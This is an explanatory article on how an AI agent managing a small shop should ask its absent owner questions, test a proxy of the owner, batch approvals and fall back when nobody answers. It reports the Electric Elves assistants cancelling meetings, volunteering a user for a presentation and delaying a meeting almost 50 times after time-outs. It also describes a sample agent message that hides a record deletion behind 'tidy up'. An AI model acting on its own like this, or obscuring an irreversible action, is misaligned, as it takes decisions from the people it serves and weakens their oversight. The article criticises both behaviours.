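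| Condition | Later tasks done correctly, across eight models |
|---|---|
| No advice about asking | 15.0–23.7% |
| Told that it may ask about lasting rules | 13.3–32.0% |
| Told to ask about one in every session | 18.2–32.1% |
| Given the relevant rule | 82.5–96.7% |

The models could usually apply a rule once they had it, but they rarely discovered one. Even for the seven models that asked questions in nearly every session, only 6 to 10 percent of the questions matched one of the user's rules.

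The test is harder than ordinary work in some ways. Wu and colleagues chose rules that went against what a helpful agent would normally do, and the simulated users didn't volunteer them. The models were also those available in spring 2026, up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. The shop's manager has the advantage of knowing much of what the weekend will involve. Before the owner leaves on Friday, it can ask which delivery firm to use if both are equally punctual and charge the same, so it doesn't need the proxy's guess about Tuesday's parcels.

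### Changed minds and unfamiliar questions

A proxy can predict an owner's decisions more reliably than the owner would repeat them, so the inconsistency people showed in the repeated surveys doesn't strictly limit a proxy's accuracy. Suppose the owner approves 90 percent of a certain kind of refund and refuses the rest for no consistent reason. If the owner decided the same cases again, the two sets of answers would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a proxy that always predicted approval would be right 90 percent of the time.

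A lasting change of mind causes more trouble. If Firm A starts damaging parcels in October, nine months of earlier bookings will point to the wrong firm. The manager should date every entry in the record and give recent decisions more weight. If the owner overrules the proxy, the manager should find out why before relying on it again for similar decisions. Preferences can also change quickly. In the workshops run by Sim and colleagues, nine of the 15 people revised their stated preferences at least once during the five scenarios.

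A proxy can fail on an unfamiliar question even if the owner's mind hasn't changed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that results on familiar tasks don't show that digital twins will work on new ones. Extra material helps only if it is relevant. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) had older models complete a personality questionnaire using a person's social-media posts. The posts didn't consistently improve the answers, and adding more didn't steadily reduce the error. By contrast, when Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell by only 2.3 points.

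A proxy with 500 of the owner's emails about product pages may predict the owner's refund decisions less accurately than one with 20 past refund decisions. If none of the owner's past decisions resembles the new one, the proxy should decline to answer.

### When the proxy and the manager share a model

The proxy's agreement may not give the manager an independent second opinion, because both may run on the same language model. Peng and colleagues found that a model's imitations of people were closer to the model's own answers than to the people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, the imitations differed by 0.175 on average from the answers the same model gave with no personal details, and by 0.252 from the answers of the person being imitated. Park and colleagues found the reverse in their revised study, where the imitation matched the person 73 percent of the time and a generic answer 64 percent.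 How much a proxy repeats its model's opinions therefore depends on the model, the question and the information about the owner.

Suppose the manager and the proxy each judge 80 percent of refunds correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right 64 percent of the time and both are wrong 4 percent of the time. When they agree, they are right in 64 out of 68 cases, or 94 percent, which is above the 90 percent threshold for paying a £50 refund.

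Now suppose that the manager and the proxy share a model, and that the proxy makes the same mistake in 60 percent of the cases the manager gets wrong. Both are then wrong in 12 percent of all cases. The proxy can still be right 80 percent of the time if both are right in 72 percent of cases. When they agree, they are right in 72 out of 84 cases, or 86 percent, which is below the threshold.

| How often the proxy repeats the manager's mistakes | Chance of being right when they agree |
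|---|---|
| 20% (independent errors) | 94% |
| 60% | 86% |
| 100% | 80% |

The owner can estimate the figure in the first column from past decisions. If the manager would have been wrong about 20 refunds and the proxy makes the same mistake on 12 of them, the figure is 60 percent. Using another company's model as the proxy may help, but the owner should measure its figure too, because different models can share the same tendencies. The owner could also use a fixed rule as the proxy. In the revised study by Park and colleagues, a conventional statistical method that learned from other people's answers was right 72.6 percent of the time, almost exactly as often as Claude was when given each person's interview and survey.

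### Testing the proxy on decisions it hasn't seen

To test the proxy, the manager hides some of the owner's past answers and has the proxy predict them.

1. Collect the owner's own decisions on one subject, leaving out provisional answers that the owner never reviewed.
2. For each decision, give the proxy only the information that existed at the time, and remove anything that reveals the answer.
3. Record its prediction, or that it declined to make one.
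4. Compare its score with simple rules, such as "always yes" or "the same as last time".
5. Ask the owner to decide some of the old cases again without seeing the first answer.

Suppose the shop has 60 past refund requests outside its policy, and the proxy makes a prediction for each.

| | Owner approved | Owner refused |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy predicted approval | 46 | 7 |
| Proxy predicted refusal | 2 | 5 |

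The proxy is right in 51 of 60 cases, or 85 percent, while always predicting approval would be right in 80 percent. But the manager pays only when the proxy predicts approval, and those predictions are right in 46 of 53 cases, or 87 percent. Paying all 53 would cost £350 in wrong refunds, while asking about them would cost £265, so the manager should keep asking for now. The owner could limit the proxy to one kind of refund, such as broken goods, and test it again. The test needs new cases, because a proxy adjusted to fit the old ones would get a misleadingly good score on them.

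If a proxy makes no errors in 60 independent cases, the owner can be 95 percent confident only that its true error rate is below about 5 percent. A proxy that is wrong 5 percent of the time still has about a 4.6 percent chance (0.95⁶⁰) of getting all 60 right. For n cases without an error, the exact 95 percent upper limit on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

| Cases without an error | Highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
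|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,200 | 0.25% |

A single error in 60 cases raises the limit to 7.7 percent, and bringing it back to 5 percent would take a total of 93 cases with only that one error. For a £50 refund, where the manager can accept an error rate of 10 percent, 30 cases without an error are enough. For the supplier contract, the manager would need to be 99.75 percent sure, so the owner would need a record of about 1,200 similar contracts. No small shop has that many, so testing couldn't justify a proxy for contracts even if the mandate allowed one.

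These figures also hold only if the cases are independent and resemble future ones. Sixty refunds for lamps from one faulty batch are closer to one case than to 60. If the shop has too few past decisions, the owner can answer invented ones, but this takes time, and at £5 a question, 60 answers cost £300. If the proxy is right on 98 percent of the refunds it approves, it saves £4 on each compared with asking, so the shop would need 75 such refunds to recover the £300. At three a month, that would take just over two years.

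## Putting questions to the owner

If the mandate rules out a proxy, or the proxy isn't accurate enough, the manager has to ask the owner. The threshold rule determines whether a question is worth asking, but it treats the answer as equally useful whenever it arrives. Suppose the manager is writing new product pages over a weekend, and the owner mentions that they are for trade customers. If the manager learns this on Friday afternoon, it can avoid spending the weekend writing for the wrong readers, but by Sunday night the information is mostly useful for deciding what to discard.

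### How an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by giving agents incomplete instructions and supplying the missing detail at set points in the work. The tasks came from *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which removes details from complete instructions. A language model splits the instructions into pieces and rates how much the task depends on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. The method deletes pieces that matter and are hard to guess, then has agents attempt the task several times to measure the effect. Pu and colleagues kept 285 incomplete tasks. Agents failed 121 of them on every attempt, got varying results on 94, and had no trouble with 70.

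The missing detail can be the goal (what to produce), an input (which file or database to use), a constraint (such as a date range or a spending limit) or the context (such as who "the team" is). Pu and colleagues also tried replacing a detail with a vague phrase. Agents could do worse with this than with a deletion, because they often responded to a phrase like "the file" by confidently picking one, whereas they had a chance to notice an obvious gap. An owner who writes "a reasonable discount" in the mandate may create the same problem.

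Gulati and colleagues tested up to four models on 84 of these tasks, in over 6,000 runs. Each model attempted each task with full instructions, with incomplete ones, and with the missing detail arriving after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the work. They measured the work by the number of actions the same model needed with full instructions. The detail came in a message from the user beginning "By the way", and the models couldn't ask for it sooner. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

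| Missing detail | Full instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Input, tool-use tasks | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |
| Goal, code repair | 83% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 46% |
| Input, code repair | 83% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 63% |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal after 10 percent of the work was almost as good as knowing it from the start. After 30 percent, about three quarters of that benefit was gone. One task asked for data in a format suited to spreadsheets, which meant a CSV file. Agents that learned this early produced one. When they learned it halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and when they learned it at 90 percent, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

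Gulati and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple limit. If C(t) is the share of the actions up to time t that depend on the missing detail, then

value of an answer at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Almost everything an agent does depends on the goal, so C(t) rises quickly. A missing file name affects only the steps that use the file, and the agent may find the file by searching. Gulati and colleagues conclude that information about inputs keeps its value until about halfway through a task. Their figures support this only weakly for the tool-use tasks, where an answer given 30 or 50 percent of the way through beat no answer by three points. In code repair, an answer at the halfway mark had a 16-point advantage.

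The claim in the study's summary that any answer after the halfway point is worse than none is also too broad. That was true of answers about inputs in the tool-use tasks, but in code repair even answers given 90 percent of the way through raised the success rate by 12 to 25 points. A third set of tasks, on office work, was so hard that neither full instructions nor timing made much difference. The groups were also small, with 18 combinations of task and model in the first row of the table and 28 in the second.

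A manager shouldn't use these percentages to schedule its questions. The tool-use tasks took between 6 and 20 actions, so 10 percent of the work was the first action or two. Ten percent of the shop's weekend is over six hours, in which a manager with several workers could do a lot of work toward the wrong goal. It should confirm the purpose of a large job before anyone starts, but it can wait to ask where the product photographs are until somebody needs them.

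### How late agents ask

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions of office work in which the agents could question a simulated user.

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question | Sessions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the work | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the work | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – | – |

Even the models that asked questions did so long after the best time to learn about the goal. They also had more encouragement than most agents get, since the prompt warned that critical information might be missing and told them to ask for it. Claude did better while asking fewer questions and asking them later, but the two models differ in too many ways to conclude that its questions were better. Newer models are much better at filling gaps, according to the HiL-Bench ranking, but the ranking doesn't measure how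 early they ask.

### Several agents with one owner

An agent that asks early may still have to wait behind other agents. The two Codex agents that needed answers about time zones and coupons come from Wang and colleagues' model of several agents sharing one person. In each period, an agent that lacks information it needs can search the records for it or do other work that doesn't depend on it. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits. The person is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. The model assigns a penalty to every search, notification and answer, and to every period in which a task remains unfinished.

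Wang and colleagues prove that an agent with other work can have reason to ask sooner than an agent with none. Suppose each hour of delay, each notification and each answer costs £1, and a search costs 10p. The owner is free half the time, and there is a 50 percent chance that the records contain the answer, in which case one search finds it. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if it finds nothing, so the owner has to answer in half of cases.

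An agent that also has an hour of other work should ask immediately. If the owner is free, the answer arrives while the agent does that work, whereas a search would have taken up the hour. If the owner is busy, the agent searches and withdraws the question if it finds the answer. This is the cheapest plan, at £3.55 on average, even though the owner now has to answer 75 percent of the time. If the software didn't let the agent search after asking, the best plan would cost £3.60 on average.

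Which question the owner should answer first also depends on everything else in the queue. Suppose three agents have questions, the owner answers one an hour, and each agent can search once while it waits.

| Question | Cost of each hour's delay | Chance that a search finds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | £4.00 | 75% |
| B | £1.00 | 10% |
| C | £0.50 | 0% |

If only A and B are waiting, the owner should answer A first. B then has a 90 percent chance of waiting another hour, which costs 90p on average. If the owner answered B first, A would have a 25 percent chance of waiting, which would cost £1 on average. Including a few pence for each search, question and answer, the total is £6.10 if A goes first and £6.14 if B does.

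When C joins the queue, the owner should answer B first, which costs £7.36 in total, compared with £7.65 for answering A first. Answering A first would probably leave both B and C in the queue. Answering B first gives A's agent time to search, and if it succeeds, only C is left. C's arrival reverses the order of A and B without changing either task, so no score calculated for each task separately can produce both orders. An AI manager that sees every question can therefore do better than workers that each mark their own question as urgent.

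Finding the best plan for many tasks takes too much computation, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation, the Pairwise Coordination Policy. It calculates the lowest cost of each task alone and of each pair of tasks sharing the owner. The difference between a pair's cost and the sum of its two separate costs is the extra cost of sharing. For example, if two agents can only wait for an owner who is free half the time, and their delays cost £4 and £1 an hour, sharing adds £2 because the less urgent task waits two more hours on average. The policy adds up these extra costs and chooses the step with the lowest estimated total.

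In 864 artificial cases with three or four tasks, the coordinated policy's average cost was only 0.07 percent above the minimum. It saved 18.2 percent compared with always asking the most urgent question, 30.6 percent compared with asking in random order, and 28.7 percent compared with searching once and then asking. The average cost of a policy that planned each task sensibly but ignored the others was only 1.1 percent higher, so most of the saving came from choosing well between searching, working and asking. Coordination became more valuable with more agents, and with 48 tasks it saved 12.1 percent compared with planning each task separately.

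The model assumes the manager knows how often the owner is free and how likely a search is to succeed. Underestimating the owner's availability raised the cost by up to 10 percent in some cases. The model also assumes the person answers one question at a time, at random moments, but Wang and colleagues point out that people often answer several in one sitting. The shop's manager should have its questions ready when the owner sits down on Monday at 09:00.

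### A limit on questions

An owner might prefer to cap the number of questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested such caps, which they call interruption budgets, on eight models in customer service and shopping tasks. The simulated users revealed their preferences only when asked. Confirmations required by the service's own rules didn't count towards the cap. Once an agent reached the cap, the software blocked further optional questions and the agent carried on without them.

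Zhang and colleagues measured how much of the user's attention each question takes, because a pointless question is more annoying than a useful one. Every question counts as 1 unit, and a language model adds up to 1 for being hard to read and up to 1 for being avoidable. Without a cap, agents asked 2.84 questions per session and earned an average task score of 49.4 out of 100.

| Questions allowed | Fall in attention cost | Fall in task score | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
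|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Capped agents kept 86 to 94 percent of the total score, but this overstates how well they did, because agents that never asked anything already earned much of it. By the fairer measure in the last column, a cap of one question lost half the benefit of asking. The researchers estimate that a cap is worthwhile if the owner would give up more than about two points of task score to save one unit of attention.

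Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on attention by only 16 percent, so the software needs to enforce a cap on questions. Such instructions can also deter useful questions. In a test by Pu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the same tasks with different descriptions of its user. Without asking questions, it completed 39.3 percent of the steps.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Steps completed |
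|---|---|---|
| Waiting beside the agent to answer | 266 | 64.9% |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 63.1% |
| No description | 186 | 62.6% |
| Very busy, to be interrupted only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 56.0% |

Increasing the number of questions from 124 to 186 gained 6.6 points, while the next 80 questions gained only 2.3. An owner who writes "don't disturb me" to avoid those last 80 may also keep the AI manager from asking some of the first 186.

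The right cap also depends on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 questions per session and gained 5.5 points from them, while GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. At the value Zhang and colleagues placed on the user's attention, three of the eight models, including GPT-6-Astra, did best with two or three questions, and the other five did best with one.

A cap doesn't help an agent choose which questions to ask. Zhang and colleagues had the agent check each question against a record of the user's earlier answers and its own findings. This reduced the demand on the user's attention by another 13 percent, mainly by removing questions that weren't worth asking. Without the record, the same check removed good and bad questions alike. A manager that reviews its questions should therefore keep a word-for-word record of the owner's earlier replies to consult.

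Some agents need to ask more questions. In the shopping tasks, each user had about seven unstated requirements, and agents with no cap on questions discovered only 31 percent of them. In a separate test on research questions, caps reduced the demand on users' attention by just 15.6 percent and lowered the score by 3.1 points.

The shop's owner could cap questions about matters within the mandate, such as the style of product pages, at two a day. The cap shouldn't cover questions about signing contracts or deleting records. If it did, a manager that had used both questions would have to wait until the next day or act without permission.

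### What a question should contain

Zhang and colleagues' scoring rules are a useful test of whether to send a question. The answer shouldn't already be in the conversation, and the agent shouldn't be able to find it with its tools. The agent should need the answer for the task, and the person it asks should be able to give it. The question should ask for one thing, explain why the agent needs it, avoid jargon, and be as short as possible while staying clear.

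Agents often fail to ask one thing at a time. In Pu and colleagues' study, a language model reviewed the agents' questions and found poor wording in 97 percent of GPT-5.2's attempts that included a question and in 45 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's. The most common fault was combining several questions into one, which can make a reply of "yes" impossible to interpret.

*Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a draft standard for recording work that people and agents share. It includes a standard message, called a "whisper", for asking a narrow question in the middle of a task. The message contains the question, a list of options, a deadline, and a default that applies if nobody answers. In one example, an agent that answers employees' questions can't tell whether parental leave is the same for adoption. It offers the personnel department three answers: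 the same, different, or decided case by case. If nobody replies by 17:00, "decided case by case" applies. The agent saves the reply so that it doesn't have to ask again.

Existing products use similar formats. OpenClaw's *Ask user* describes a tool that lets the agent ask its user one to three questions, each a single sentence with two to four options. Only the main agent has the tool, so subagents can't contact the user directly. By default, a question expires after 15 minutes, and OpenClaw then has the agent continue using its best judgement. That limit may suit someone at a keyboard, but not an owner who is away for the weekend.

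The whisper format has no separate fields for a recommendation or for the facts behind the question, and an owner deciding on a contract needs both. Adding them won't necessarily make the question more tiring. In Zhang and colleagues' study, two people compared 60 pairs of conversations, with the same number of questions in each half of a pair. They judged the conversation with the higher attention cost to be more tiring 75 percent of the time. The number of words in the questions predicted their choice only 57 percent of the time, little better than chance. With such a small sample, these results are suggestive at most.

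### Rewriting the question about the contract

Suppose the supplier's offer arrives on Friday at 19:00, an hour after the owner has left, and the manager sends this message:

> The supplier has made us a great offer but it runs out soon. OK to sign? And shall I tidy up the old customer records while I'm at it?

Suppose an AI manager sends its busy owner one message asking for approval of a "great" contract and permission to "tidy up" some records. If the owner replies "fine", that could authorise a £24,000 contract, an irreversible deletion, both or neither. The message calls the contract "great" instead of giving the figures, and it includes no price or date. "Tidy up" hides the manager's intention to delete the records. The question about the records can wait until Monday, so the manager should leave it out of this message.

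Whether the contract makes money depends largely on whether the owner plans to drop the product line. Only the owner knows that, so the manager should focus its message on that question.

| Part | CHAP field | Message |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | question | Should I sign the attached 12-month supplier contract for £24,000? |
| Options | options | (1) Sign this draft. (2) Decline. (3) Wait until Monday and risk losing the offer. |
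| Recommendation | None | Sign if you will keep selling this product line all year. Decline if you may drop it. |
| Facts | None | I expect a gain of about £3,000 if you keep the line and a loss of about £2,000 if you drop it. We can't cancel early. I have asked the supplier to extend the offer and have had no reply. |
| Deadline | deadline | Sunday, 11:00. The offer ends at noon. |
| If there is no reply | default_if_no_answer | Option 3. I won't sign. |

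The deadline leaves an hour to return the signed contract. The manager asked for an extension before writing, which it could do without permission because the mandate lets it negotiate. Option 1 refers to a specific draft. In CHAP, an approval can include a code calculated from the exact contents of a document, so if the supplier later changes a clause, the approval no longer matches the document.

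A recommendation saves the owner time but may also sway the decision. This one states the condition it depends on, so the owner has to think about the product line before choosing. "I recommend signing" alone would be easier to accept without thinking.

### Approvals without attention

An owner who receives too many requests may stop reading them, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". Claude Code users accept 93 percent of permission prompts, but that rate is weak evidence of carelessness. If 2 requests in 100 are dangerous, a perfect reviewer accepts 98 percent and somebody who never reads them accepts 100 percent. Much better evidence comes from a test in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands hidden in coding sessions, and missed more as a session went on.

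Hospitals have a similar problem, known as *alarm fatigue*. So many patient-monitor alarms need no action that staff respond more slowly and may miss one that matters. A related problem, *automation bias*, is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. In a 1999 experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, people monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, people using it were more likely to miss the event than people who had no aid. An owner who has accepted 50 good recommendations from the manager may be less likely to notice a bad one.

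Too many permission prompts can also lead people to turn them all off. Claude Code has a setting for this, which Anthropic lists as one of two ways users escaped approval fatigue. The other was a sandbox, which is safer but takes more work to set up. Anthropic responded with auto mode, which it has since made the default on its Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. The company acknowledges that the change is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

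Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to watching for trouble. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that they approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. It also reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. The shop's owner can't watch anything from Friday to Monday, so the few questions that reach the owner need proper attention.

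A log of approvals can't show whether they did. Shahid and colleagues warn that a badly designed review process can encourage "mechanical approval", and that CHAP doesn't protect against a person approving something unread. The manager can make this less likely by asking for information, as in the contract question, because the owner has to consider whether the product line will continue in order to answer. It should also keep serious requests separate from routine ones, since the owner could easily miss a request to delete customer records in a list of font changes.

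### Saving questions for later

The manager can also reduce interruptions by collecting questions and sending them together, but then some tasks wait longer. Suppose the £5 cost of asking is made up of £4 for the interruption and £1 for reading and answering. On an ordinary working day the manager has two questions an hour, and each question costs 25p for every hour it waits. The table leaves out the £1 because it is the same however the manager groups the questions.

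| Questions sent | Interruptions, per hour | Waiting, per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | £8.00 | £0.00 | £8.00 |
| Every hour | £4.00 | £0.25 | £4.25 |
| Every 4 hours | £1.00 | £1.00 | £2.00 |
| Every 8 hours | £0.50 | £2.00 | £2.50 |

If questions arrive steadily, the best interval is

√(2 × cost of an interruption ÷ (questions per hour × cost of an hour's wait))

which here is √(8 ÷ 0.5), or 4 hours. If waiting were four times as expensive, the best interval would halve to 2 hours.

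This calculation assumes that the owner reads the eighth question as carefully as the first. If not, the manager should send shorter lists or put the most serious decisions first. Each question also needs its own answer, since a single "approve all" button would recreate the problem of the combined question. A cap on messages can encourage longer lists. Zhang and colleagues counted a message with several requests as one interruption, which gives an agent a reason to combine requests. However, they found that their reviewing agent saved attention mostly by asking less often.

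Questions about the goal of a job usually shouldn't wait for the next list. If a worker is about to spend four hours on pages for the wrong customers, the delay costs far more than 25p an hour. The manager can ask at once, or give the worker something else to do until the list goes out. When the manager sends an urgent question, it can add a few others that are ready, because the owner has already been interrupted. These should be listed separately below the urgent one.

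The manager should send the contract question by itself on Friday evening, because the owner may only glance at a phone once before Sunday and nothing else in the queue has a deadline before Monday. The manager can put the customer records and any doubtful refunds on a short list for 09:00, with the records first.

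## Keeping work going when the owner does not answer

By Saturday evening, the manager's question about the supplier contract has been on the owner's phone for almost a day. The manager can't tell whether the owner is thinking it over or hasn't seen it, and the offer ends Sunday at noon. The manager therefore needs a *fallback*, meaning what it will do if no answer arrives by a stated time. It already told the owner in its message that its fallback was not to sign. That is safe, but it gives up a contract the owner might have wanted.

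### The Electric Elves

In 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California learned what happens when software assistants have poor fallbacks. Scerri and colleagues describe how each member of the group had a software agent, called Friday, that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give presentations. The agents' hardest regular task was judging whether a user would get to a meeting on time. The user usually knew best, but the other people at the meeting couldn't wait indefinitely for an answer.

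The first version of Friday learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts, asked what the user wanted, and asked whether it could make such decisions alone in future. It learned one set of rules for what to do and another for when to ask. This worked well in early tests, but when Friday had learned to ask about a decision, it waited indefinitely for a reply. Colleagues went to the meeting room and wasted time there because one person hadn't answered a message.

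The researchers added a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without a reply. Performance improved, but when the system ran day and night it produced some dramatic failures:

- One Friday cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had drawn too broad a rule from past cases.
- Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out.
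- A third delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. It was correctly applying a rule it had learned, but the rule ignored the nuisance to everybody else.
- After another time-out, a Friday volunteered its user for a presentation he didn't want to give.

A five-minute time-out was far too short for some of these questions. Users took about five minutes on average to answer at their desks, an hour on a handheld device, and two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If a reply is equally likely at every moment, which is roughly what Scerri and colleagues assume, 63 percent of replies from a desk would arrive within five minutes, compared with 8 percent from a handheld device and fewer than 1 in 500 about presentations. When the time-out expired, the decision went back to the agent, which had asked the user because it wasn't good enough at making that decision.

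### Planning more than one step

Scerri and colleagues replaced the time-out with a *transfer-of-control strategy*, a planned sequence that sets out who may make the decision, for how long, and what the agent will do to gain time. They write each strategy as a string of letters. H gives the decision to the human, A gives it to the agent, and D means the agent changes its arrangements with others, for example by delaying a meeting. Waiting indefinitely is H, and the five-minute time-out is H(5)A. In HDA, the agent asks, delays the meeting if there is no reply, and decides alone only if the extra time also runs out.

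They compare strategies by expected utility. If the agent asks and then waits for as long as it takes, this is

EU(H) = ∫ P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt

Here P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H(t) is the average value of the human's decision, and W(t) is the harm done by waiting until then. If the agent takes the decision back at time T, the formula becomes

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × (Q_H(t) − W(t)) dt + S(T) × (Q_A(T) − W(T))

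where S(T) is the chance that no reply has come by T and Q_A(T) is the value of the agent's own decision. A D step has a fixed price and, in effect, turns back the clock on W.

They use this model to prove that an agent should take a decision back once the expected harm from further waiting exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the harm builds up at a steady rate and a reply stays just as likely over time, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting until it gets one. The customer records are close to this case, since each extra day of storage costs the same. A meeting is different because the harm grows faster as more people sit waiting.

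Gaining time helps most when the chance of a reply is moderate, because extra time makes no difference if the owner is about to answer or won't answer at all. The best number of delays varies from case to case, partly because each one may annoy other people more than the last.

The table shows some of the values they calculated for a meeting, on an arbitrary scale.

| Situation | Decide alone (A) | Wait indefinitely (H) | Ask, then decide (HA) | Ask, delay, then decide (HDA) |
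|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small meeting, user in the office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
| Small meeting, user out of the department | 14.8 | −60 million | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large meeting, user out of the department and not central to it | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

The enormous losses come from assuming that the harm of waiting grows exponentially, so only their direction is very informative. The bottom row is more useful because it shows that when the user is hard to reach and a delay would disturb many people, asking is no better than deciding alone, and delaying makes things worse.

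The new Fridays chose each step with a Markov decision process, a standard method for planning when outcomes are uncertain. The process accounted for the user's location, the time and the importance of the meeting. An infinite penalty ruled out a fourth delay of the same meeting. Users could also add their own rules, some of which barred Friday from moving meetings to lunchtime.

About ten people used the system heavily from June to December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. The users' meetings were delayed about half the time, and Friday usually decided on at least half of those delays itself. None of the four failures happened again. The remaining mistakes were mostly small, such as asking the user a few minutes too early. This before-and-after comparison in the developers' own office is weaker evidence than a controlled trial. Some users also began arriving early in case their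 agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. The team's retrospective, *Electric Elves* (2008), lists privacy and social norms among the problems they hadn't expected.

A small shop probably doesn't need a full planner. The researchers found that when Friday chose a presenter for research meetings, conditions hardly varied from week to week. Three lines of code that waited for the human team leader and then decided gave nearly the same results as the full planner. The owner can write one fallback for each kind of decision, provided somebody has worked out beforehand what each fallback is worth.

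### The supplier contract on Sunday at noon

Suppose the supplier changes the offer so that a mistake would be much more expensive. The £24,000 contract now comes in two versions, each for a different product line, and the shop will keep only one line. The right version gains the shop £3,000, but the wrong one leaves it with goods it can't sell and loses the full £24,000. Only the owner knows which line will stay, so the owner's decision is worth £3,000 on average, while letting the offer lapse is worth nothing.

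The chance that the owner replies by Sunday noon is 50 percent. The supplier will keep the offer open until Monday evening for £200, which raises the chance of a reply in time to 95 percent. The manager's own guess about the product line has a 70 percent chance of being right.

| Plan | Strategy | Calculation | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign on the guess | A | 0.7 × £3,000 − 0.3 × £24,000 | −£5,100 |
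| Ask, then sign on the guess if there is no reply | HA | 0.5 × £3,000 − 0.5 × £5,100 | −£1,050 |
| Ask, then let the offer lapse | H | 0.5 × £3,000 | £1,500 |
| Buy the extension at once and ask | DH | 0.95 × £3,000 − £200 | £2,650 |
| Ask, and buy the extension only if there is no reply | HDH | 0.95 × £3,000 − 0.5 × £200 | £2,750 |

In the last three plans, the offer lapses if the owner never answers. The second plan is the Fridays' time-out with a longer wait, and it does worse than giving up the contract. Signing on the guess would be better than doing nothing only if the guess were 89 percent reliable, and better than the best plan only if the guess were over 99 percent reliable. In any case, Friday's mandate forbids the manager to sign.

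Buying the extension late saves £100 on average, because half the time the owner replies and the shop doesn't need it. But the supplier may not answer messages on a Sunday morning. If the chance of getting the extension on Sunday is below 92 percent, the manager should buy it on Friday. The manager can check by asking the supplier on Friday how late it will sell one.

The mandate lets the manager negotiate with suppliers but not pay them to wait. Without permission to spend the £200, the manager's best plan is worth £1,500, so the missing permission costs the shop £1,250 on average. The owner could add an entry such as "may spend up to £200 to keep an offer open until I am back".

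The entry should also cover repeated extensions. Judged on its own, another £200 extension pays for itself if it raises the chance of a reply by about 7 percentage points. A manager that is too optimistic about the owner answering the phone could keep concluding that one more is worthwhile. The meeting was delayed about fifty times, and fifty extensions would cost £10,000. A limit of one or two extensions is crude, but it doesn't depend on the manager's estimate.

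### When silence counts as consent

The manager might instead write, "I will sign on Sunday at 11:00 unless you object," as some organisations do. NATO, for example, has a *silence procedure* for written decisions when its members' representatives can't give their governments' positions at a meeting. Leo Michel explains it in a memo for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, FOI (2024). The chair circulates the proposal with a deadline, and it passes unless a member "breaks silence" by objecting in writing. An objection normally sends the proposal back to a committee. NATO officials routinely consult members beforehand, so members have usually heard of the proposal already.

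Silence under this procedure doesn't have to mean approval. In 1999 the Greek government didn't break silence over NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, although polls showed that 95 percent of the Greek public opposed it. Greece then stayed out of the combat missions. The government had read the proposal, knew how NATO would treat its silence, and chose to say nothing.

Open-source software projects have a similar custom called *lazy consensus*. In Apache Software Foundation projects, someone with a plan announces it in a public email, usually waits 72 hours, and goes ahead if nobody objects. Anyone who objects should give a reason. Apache justifies the custom on the grounds that version control software stores every earlier state of a project, so changes can be undone. Anyone relying on lazy consensus must be prepared to roll the work back, and everyone who cares about the project has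 to keep watching what happens in it.

Some decisions are too important to treat silence as agreement. An Apache project needs at least three explicit votes in favour before it publishes a release, and the Apache Software Foundation doesn't assume a yes even from the release manager. Apache gives legal and procedural reasons for formal votes, but a release is also hard to take back once people have downloaded it. The *Decision making process* of DataLad, another open-source project, requires at least 96 hours before silence counts as agreement, and excludes decisions about the project's strategic direction from this rule.

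By these standards, the weekend is too short for the shop's manager to treat the owner's silence as consent. If the manager announces a plan on Friday at 18:00, the 72 hours end on Monday at 18:00, nine hours after the owner is back. The shop also has only the owner, who may be asleep, to object to a bad plan, while an Apache project has everyone on its mailing list.

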